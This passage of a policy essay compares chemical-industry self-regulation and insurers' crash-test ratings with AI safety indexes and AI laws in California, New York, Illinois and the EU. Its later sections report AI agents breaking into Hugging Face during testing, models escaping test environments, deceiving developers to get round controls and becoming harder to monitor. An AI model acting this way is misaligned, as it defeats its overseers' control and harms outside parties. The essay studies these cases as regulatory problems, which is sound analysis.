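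Members also had to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested this by telephoning 192 members' plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. These plants were under a commitment to disclose, whereas an AI company that ignores the Future of Life Institute's survey breaks no promise.

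### Who joined

Membership of a respected programme can be most valuable to a company with a poor record, which can point to the code after an accident as evidence that it took the usual precautions. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, and the association can't keep the bad ones out, poor performers have a reason to join for this protection. Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem is moral hazard, in which a company joins and then makes less effort because membership has reduced the pressure on it.

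King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they polluted more than others in their line of business, were larger, had well-known names, or operated in dirtier parts of the industry.

This doesn't prove that the dirtier companies joined to shield themselves from criticism. The association existed long before the code, and most of the 130 companies in the study that were members in 1990 had probably joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, because they knew about the code. They were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though the difference was smaller. But the companies that left were relatively dirty too, so there was no sign of clean members leaving to protect their reputations.

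### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, which the studies of KLD's ratings did not do. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others like it:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, industry and year*

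From 1990 onwards, members improved on this measure slightly more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant, but not once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. That version of the test uses only data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped.

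They also looked at total emissions before and after the programme began. Adding up their published coefficients gives the change in the yearly rate of improvement, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for permanent differences | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, allowing for permanent differences | +19.3 | +10.7 |

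King and Lenox say that members improved no faster after 1990 than before. That is consistent with the company-level figures, but in the plant-level figures members did improve faster after 1990, although their rate of improvement rose less than that of non-members.

One explanation they offer is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, it may have had benefits that a comparison of members with non-members would not show, much as ratings of some firms can influence their unrated competitors. But other changes around 1990 could also explain the improvement.

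### A stricter test of pollution

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox's data on plants' output were too unreliable. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also wanted to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

An early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Such differences let researchers estimate how membership affects a plant.

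The method assumes that Dow doesn't also use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. That assumption is doubtful, but in this example the error would make the programme look better than it was.

The early version covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no clear effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In a simple comparison, members' pollution per employee was roughly 20 per cent higher than non-members', but correcting for which companies joined reduced the difference to between 3 and 5 per cent. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of company that joined, as adverse selection would predict.

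The final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, was less favourable to the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so that increase would cancel about four years of decline. The two versions differ, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither found that the average member's plant became cleaner.

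### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers got a more encouraging result for accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that the programme prevented about three such accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69 per cent.

Members actually had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The estimated benefit comes from a statistical model of how many accidents members would have had without the programme:

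| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Without the programme | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first two rows can't both be right, because accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes are a subset of all serious accidents and so can't be more common. The model estimated each row separately from only a few hundred accidents, so the inconsistency is probably due to imprecise estimates. The first two reductions are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use, and the third isn't significant. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

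The benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme mainly helped its early members, or that other companies caught up. It may well have prevented some accidents in its first decade, but the 69 per cent figure is too uncertain to quote without these caveats.

### Why accidents and not pollution?

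Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that members gained much more from preventing accidents than from reducing pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were legal to release.

Preventing accidents could also be cheaper than cutting pollution, which often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Managers can do a lot to prevent accidents by paying attention, auditing their plants and correcting mistakes, and workers have an interest in helping them. The programme was better suited to preventing accidents because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings.

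Those peers had their own reason to care about accidents, because one chemical company's accident could harm the others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the industry had set up its programme. Routine emissions rarely make news the way accidents do.

That decrease is good for the industry but ambiguous evidence about safety. Outsiders may have been right to think that the other companies had become more careful, or the programme may have reassured them without making those companies safer. Either way, a company that loses less from a competitor's accident has less reason to press that competitor to improve.

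### Outside certification

In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these didn't measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it approved certification by independent auditors. Members had to obtain a certificate between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

King and Lenox may have contributed to this change. King writes on the Tuck School of Business website that a federal report credited their research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise". If so, this would be a rare case of an outside evaluation changing an industry's rules.

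But compulsory certification doesn't seem to have changed members' emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification became compulsory. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The accident result is less conclusive because serious accidents are rare. The paper's 2014 draft included only 150, even with a larger sample.

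One possible reason for the lack of effect on emissions is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, so a company with modest goals could pass. In an earlier draft from 2013, Vidovic and colleagues mention another possible reason, which is that the law covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do most of the same things by the time the audits began.

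These studies can't show whether the threat of expulsion would work, because nobody had seen the association carry it out. The association also refused repeated requests from Li and colleagues for membership records covering 2002 to 2004.

The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Twice, the institute gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with making nuclear power much safer. They think industry codes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and don't compete with it.

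### Joint promises by AI companies

Like Responsible Care, the White House and Seoul commitments leave companies a lot of room to decide what counts as compliance. Certification wouldn't fix this if auditors checked only that a developer had a safety framework and followed it. They would also need to check results, such as how often a model gets round its restrictions.

The chemical evidence also suggests that AI companies are most likely to keep promises that serve their own interests. A developer already wants to protect its model weights and stop its agents from damaging its own systems, and a joint code could help companies share good methods for both. The code would probably do less to prevent fraud or harassment by people using the models, because the victims are mostly outsiders and the developer may lose customers if it tightens controls.

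Adverse selection looks like a smaller problem in AI so far than in Responsible Care, which attracted relatively dirty companies. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored better than those that joined later. Moral hazard is easier to find in AI, for example in Mistral's long-overdue safety framework.

There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, which should make it easier for them to watch each other. The nuclear industry had the same advantage. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival, as an AI company that stops to fix a model might. The nuclear operators' institute could also take a problem to a regulator with the power to close the plant, and an AI industry body would need a regulator with similar power over AI companies.

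## Insurers' crash-test ratings for cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private American non-profit, can't order car makers to do anything, but they have repeatedly redesigned cars to do well in its crash tests. They have responded more clearly to the IIHS than chemical companies did to their own association.

Insurers pay for the tests. IIHS's *Membership* lists more than 100 companies, which together account for 94 per cent of America's private car liability premiums and contribute in proportion to their premiums. Insurers pay out when cars injure people, so they gain if carmakers build safer ones.

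### How a car gets its rating

IIHS has rated cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor since 1995. It buys the cars from dealers like any other customer, according to its *About our tests*. In a frontal test, engineers crash the car into a barrier and measure intrusion, which is how far the structure collapses into the space where people sit. Sensors in a dummy indicate the likely injuries. Technicians also put greasepaint on the dummy's head, knees and lower legs to show what those parts hit.

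A crash test produces the same evidence whether or not the carmaker cooperates, so a carmaker can't avoid a rating by ignoring a questionnaire. AI companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey also got grades, but the reviewers had less evidence to go on.

IIHS tends to choose the best-selling models and usually skips expensive niche cars and vehicles over 5,000 pounds (PropertyCasualty360, 2017), although makers can nominate a model for testing.

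Some ratings also rely on tests that carmakers ran themselves. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) requires them to submit video, photographs, intrusion measurements and the dummy's sensor data. For one of the hardest frontal tests, IIHS accepts a carmaker's own results only for redesigns of models it has already rated. IIHS destroys the detailed data afterwards, so outsiders can't recheck them, but carmakers still have to provide far more evidence than they would by ticking a box on a survey.

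### The small-overlap test

By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS studied frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings, and found that in about a quarter of them only a front corner had hit something. The structures that absorb a crash are mainly in the middle half of a car's front. When a corner hits a tree, the force bypasses them and can drive the wheel back into the footwell.

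In IIHS's new test, 25 per cent of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Gardner Business Media's *Luxury Cars Fare Poorly in New IIHS Crash Test* noted that federal standards did not require cars to pass such a test.

The first results, in August 2012, covered 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, while the Infiniti G was rated acceptable, four cars marginal, including the BMW 3 Series, and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s, according to Automotive Fleet, so other makers could have found the problem without waiting for a rating. IIHS's president said most automakers designed their cars to do very well on the existing tests.

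Thirteen carmakers had redesigned models by 2014. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of eight models before and after the changes, in which intrusion fell by 6 to 45 centimetres. Every redesign reinforced the space around the occupants, and a third of them added structures that help the car glance off the barrier.

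In three cases the likely injuries got worse. A stiffer car slows down more abruptly, and one that glances off throws the dummy further sideways. These makers had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough for this. An index based only on whether a maker had reinforced the car would have scored all three higher.

Only about 10 per cent of the cars IIHS tested at the start of the programme were rated good, and 40 per cent were rated poor. By March 2023 virtually every car it tested was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Some makers were slower to improve. The Ford Explorer was still on sale with a marginal rating for the driver's side when Leftlane News (2018) reported that Ford was redesigning it.

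### How many lives did it save?

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable, so there is little sign that moving from acceptable to good helps much. For cars rated marginal, it was 5 per cent and not statistically significant.

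Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. The benefit is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates. But redesigned cars often have other improvements, which may account for some of the 12 per cent.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen:

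*lives saved in a year = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)*

D is the number of people who died in rated cars that year, and E is how much lower the death rate was in cars rated good than in all other rated cars. G is the share of rated cars on the road that were rated good, and G₀ is that share at the start. For five tests together, the total is 48,352 lives saved between 1999 and 2024, including about 3,600 from the driver-side small-overlap test.

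The estimate of 3,600 lives saved is probably too high. Schumacher and colleagues put E at 20 per cent for people wearing seat belts and 25 per cent for those without, well above Teoh and Monfort's 12 per cent. One likely reason is that Schumacher and colleagues divided deaths by registered cars, not by crashes. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking, which prevents some crashes, so the higher figures may include lives saved by braking rather than by the car's structure. Using 12 per cent in the formula instead gives between 1,700 and 2,000 lives.

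IIHS staff wrote both studies, and the second is a preprint. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has been more cautious. Apart from the first few years of its own ratings, it did not separately credit crash-test programmes with saving lives, because it had already counted the improvements made to cars at the same time.

Even the lower estimate is a reduction in harm, which has not been shown for the restaurant grades. But IIHS (2026) overstates the return on investment by putting it at nearly 900-fold. It divides the value of the lives saved by the $600 million that insurers gave IIHS, and leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger cars and presumably charged their customers.

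### The side that nobody rated

IIHS placed the barrier on the driver's side because every car has a driver. In 2016 it crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings. The results, from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), were:

| Car | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Structure on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Similar |
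| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that the left and right sides of each of these cars were built differently. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used thicker or stronger material on the driver's side only.

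This is another example of reactivity, because makers improved what the grader measured. It is also the best evidence that the ratings caused the redesigns. Both sides of a RAV4 have the same maker, customers and regulator, but only one side had a small-overlap rating. General progress in engineering should have strengthened both sides.

The steering column and pedals may brace the driver's side a little, which could explain small differences such as the CR-V's but can't easily explain a 13-inch difference. IIHS also ran its older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Makers had a reason to strengthen both sides for that test, because they sell many of these models worldwide and other organisations run it on the opposite side in countries where people drive on the left. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers had no such reason to strengthen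 both sides for it.

The carmakers weren't necessarily cynical, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a family that bought a RAV4 for its good rating had no way of knowing that the rating covered only one front seat.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Gray (2018) reported that the Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee were rated poor a year later. In the Jeep, the dummy's head hit the dashboard through the airbag and then swung outside the car. By 2023 nearly every car tested was rated good on both sides. Since 2024 IIHS has combined the two results in one rating, so makers no longer have a separate driver's-side rating to advertise. The benefit so far looks small. Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with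 saving about 185 lives, and found that the death rate among people wearing belts was only 3 per cent lower.

The same thing happened in the back seat when IIHS added a rear dummy to its original frontal test in 2022. *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that all 13 models protected the driver very well, but only four earned a good rating when the rating included the rear passenger. In 2025 IIHS made rear-seat protection a condition of its safety awards, and far fewer models won one, according to IIHS's *News releases*.

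So a crash test becomes outdated, and the grader has to keep finding what it missed. Changing a test makes results hard to compare over time, as happened when the transparency index replaced most of its indicators. IIHS has partly avoided this by running old and new versions side by side. It kept the original frontal test until 2024, two years after introducing the harder one (IIHS, 2025). An AI index could do the same for a year or two whenever it changes its criteria.

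### What an AI index would need

The crash ratings worked because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had a physical test, a harm it could measure, buyers who compared cars, and funding from insurers, who gained from safer cars. AI safety indexes meet these conditions only in part.

Benchmarks are the nearest equivalent to a crash test, but a developer can change its model the day after the test, whereas a car from a dealer stays as it was built. No benchmark covers a company's emergency plan or its treatment of whistleblowers, so graders still have to rely on what the company tells them about both.

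Harm from AI is also harder to observe than harm from car crashes. A federal database covers every fatal crash on America's public roads, and IIHS used crash records both to choose the small-overlap test and to check whether cars with good ratings had fewer deaths. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI, so a company can score highly on an index for years without anyone learning which dangers the indicators missed.

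Carmakers know that buyers consult the ratings. Buyers have many models to choose from, and a car with a good rating better protects their own families. With AI, much of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the product, such as those whose photographs Grok altered. IIHS was slow to rate how well cars protect people outside them. It didn't start testing whether cars brake for pedestrians until 2019, 24 years after its first crash tests. At first it tested only in daylight, though most fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark.

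Insurers fund IIHS, and their claims records help it decide what to test. It began rating automatic braking in 2013 because the claims showed fewer crashes among cars that had it. The Future of Life Institute has no comparable funder, and it campaigns for regulation, whereas IIHS says it does not lobby. Insurers that cover businesses against losses from AI could eventually want independent ratings too, because safer AI would mean fewer losses to cover. But they would need enough claims to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and a catastrophe that bankrupted an insurer would provide that evidence too late for the insurer to use it.

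### The law beneath the ratings

American cars have had to meet federal safety standards since 1968, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration started its own crash-test ratings in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) set out to get carmakers to go beyond both. Even cars that IIHS rated poor had to meet the legal minimum, so it never had to use its ratings to get carmakers to fit seat belts.

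Schumacher and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone, about half of them through seat belts. NHTSA credits federal standards with saving most of these lives. IIHS estimates that its own tests saved 48,352 lives over 26 years. The two estimates use different methods and may overlap, but the standards have clearly saved many more lives.

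The government has also made some of what IIHS rewarded a legal requirement. Its 2010 standard for head-restraint height and position matched IIHS's requirements. In 2009, the year IIHS began rating roof strength, the government published a tougher roof standard, which covered all new vehicles by 2016 or 2017. IIHS dropped its roof test in 2022 because virtually every car was rated good and, it said, the law now required something similar. Schumacher and colleagues repeat that explanation, but elsewhere they put the legal requirement in the low range of IIHS's marginal rating. If that is right, a carmaker can now legally sell a car with a much weaker roof than a good rating required, and IIHS no longer runs the test that would reveal it.

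## Laws that require what the indexes ask for

In AI, grades came before laws, whereas American cars had to meet federal safety standards for more than 25 years before the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating them. The transparency index appeared in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's index in late 2024. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose AI began in August 2025, and California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The large developers have faced grades alone and then grades combined with law, so the two periods can be roughly compared.

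### The four regimes

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let independent experts check their work. The table shows what each law requires on these points. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
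|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Disclose safety practices | Give it to the regulator; publish a summary if needed |
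| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No specific protection | Protection and confidential channels | General EU whistleblower law |
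| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that violates its own framework also violates the law. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Future of Life Institute can only lower a company's grade for either violation.

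SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller companies that train such models must publish basic facts about them and report serious incidents, but the law sets civil penalties only for companies above the revenue threshold. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue could therefore avoid most of the law, whereas an index can grade any company.

New York's law became much weaker before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required an annual independent audit, protected whistleblowers and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments removed all three and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1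 million and $3 million. Most of the changes aligned the law with California's.

New York did keep some stronger provisions, including conditions on operating that an index cannot impose. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs.

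Illinois requires the audit that New York had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the law a move from transparency to verification. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and sets 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The audit could fill a gap in the index, whose evidence included no independent verification of internal tests at any of the nine companies. But it is a compliance audit, and outside certification of chemical companies' management systems had no discernible effect on their emissions.

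The EU's penalty is the only one of the four that grows with the size of the company:

*maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover*

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while one violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. The state laws count violations separately, so repeated violations would narrow the gap.

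### What the state laws leave out

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

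The attack on Hugging Face would most plausibly qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute each of these conditions. The EU's code fits the case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

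When a company reports to California, outsiders may learn little. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary containing only anonymous, combined figures. New York's first summary is due in 2028. An index could use these summaries to describe the industry but not to grade individual companies.

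SB 53's main whistleblower protections also cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team would have to rely on California's general labour law. Covered employees can sue, a right no index can give them. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

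The state laws mostly leave the content of a framework to the developer. SB 53, for example, does not define what level of risk is too high. It requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it did not prohibit the change.

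Developers must also send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This requirement goes further than most voluntary disclosure, and it matters because an AI agent can cause damage before a company releases it.

### The European Commission's questions

In August 2026, the European Commission sent AI companies its own questions, backed by much more power than the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Commission's powers from 2 August include demanding documents, getting access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Detailed rules for testing models and conducting proceedings to impose fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

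More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

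According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of questions. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other targeted companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the regulator. The Future of Life Institute can also follow up with companies that don't respond, but it can't penalise them.

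It is less clear that every company had to reply. The Commission called the document a "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems but can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act separately lets the Commission require information, with fines for developers that don't comply. The second rule seems more likely to apply here, since the requests went to developers of such models. Under either rule, a false answer can lead to a fine.

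The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that companies had answered the first safety questions and that her officials were analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This doesn't yet show that a legal request gets answers where a survey fails, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two recipients named in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, had also answered the institute's survey. Knowing whether xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received questions and replied would be more informative, but the Commission hasn't published a list.

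On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their security incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises them. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

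Compulsory reporting backed by fines can make a company disclose what it knows, but it can't produce logs that the company never kept. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission may also face a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU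 market, as happened at Hugging Face. If a court rejected that interpretation, the Commission would lose much of its power over the kind of incident that has worried it most.

In November, Virkkunen still spoke of formal investigations as a possible next step, although some reports describe the questions as an investigation. The Commission seems to have issued no fine by early December. The public has learned less from the Commission than from the institute, which published the answers to its survey in full.

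### Did deadlines move companies more than grades?

The table compares the main safety frameworks with the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and the nearest outside deadline.

| Document | Date | Latest index edition | Nearby deadline or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, first framework | May 2024 | None | Seoul summit that month |
| Meta, first framework | February 2025 | December 2024 | Deadline for the Seoul commitments that month |
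| xAI, draft framework | February 2025 | December 2024 | Deadline for the Seoul commitments that month |
| OpenAI, revised framework | April 2025 | December 2024 | None close |
| xAI, final framework | 20 August 2025 | July 2025 | EU duties began 18 days earlier |
| Google DeepMind, third version | September 2025 | July 2025 | EU duties began seven weeks earlier |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | December 2025 | SB 53 took effect eight weeks earlier |
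| Meta, new framework | 7 April 2026 | December 2025 | SB 53 in force; Muse Spark launched the next day |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | December 2025 | Seoul deadline 16 months earlier |

The first companies to publish frameworks did so without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, before the institute had graded anyone and before any of these legal duties applied. SB 53 acknowledges that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice.

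The dates for Meta and xAI in 2025 suggest that a firm deadline matters even when no law enforces it. The companies' Seoul promise explains the timing much better than the index, which had appeared only about two months earlier and may have added a little pressure.

xAI's final framework came soon after both a poor grade and the start of its EU duties. The content points towards the law. Making the text vaguer would be a strange way to seek a better grade, but it makes sense for a company that expects a regulator to hold it to its words, unless xAI only wanted to drop the thresholds that Grok 4 had crossed.

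Meta's 2026 framework is probably the best evidence of SB 53's influence. Meta published it a day before launching Muse Spark, a launch covered in Axios's *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). SB 53 requires disclosures about risk when a company releases a model, so companies would tend to publish such documents around a launch. But they often did so before the law existed, so the timing alone doesn't show that the law prompted Meta to publish.

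None of these comparisons can isolate the index's effect, because every edition since late 2024 has come within a few months of a summit, a legal deadline or a new law. Still, no developer in the table published or strengthened a framework soon after a grade without another obvious reason to do so. OpenAI's April 2025 revision was not close to a deadline, but it came four months after the index and weakened the company's commitments.

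The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulatory environment, not their own leadership on safety. If so, the index partly measures the effects of the law. The institute also criticises the three companies for deferring entirely to the government on how to control highly advanced AI, so regulation may have given them a minimum standard without much reason to exceed it.

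Governments can act much faster than these deadlines suggest. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The order came under export-control rules, not an AI safety law. Whether or not the decision was wise, it took a frontier model off the market, which no index grade has done.

### Why did a European company come last?

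Mistral got the lowest score in the 2026 index, even though it is based in France, under the strictest of the four regimes. The score can't show whether enforcement of the EU's law works, because evidence collection for the index ended two months before the Commission could impose fines.

The EU's requirements also differ from the index's criteria. A developer that follows the code must give the regulator its framework, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So Mistral may have given officials documents that the graders never saw. The Act also doesn't require a company to discuss existential risk or endorse a ban on superintelligence, and the index counts both.

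The EU's duties had applied for ten months when the index closed, but Mistral still had no public framework. Without a penalty attached, the duties seem to have changed little that outsiders could see.

### How self-regulation can keep a law away

Companies may improve voluntarily because they want to avoid a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out how this works in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up. The public then decides whether to organise and campaign for regulation, which costs time and money. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. In simplified form, people campaign only if:

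*value of the expected law − value of what companies already do > cost of campaigning*

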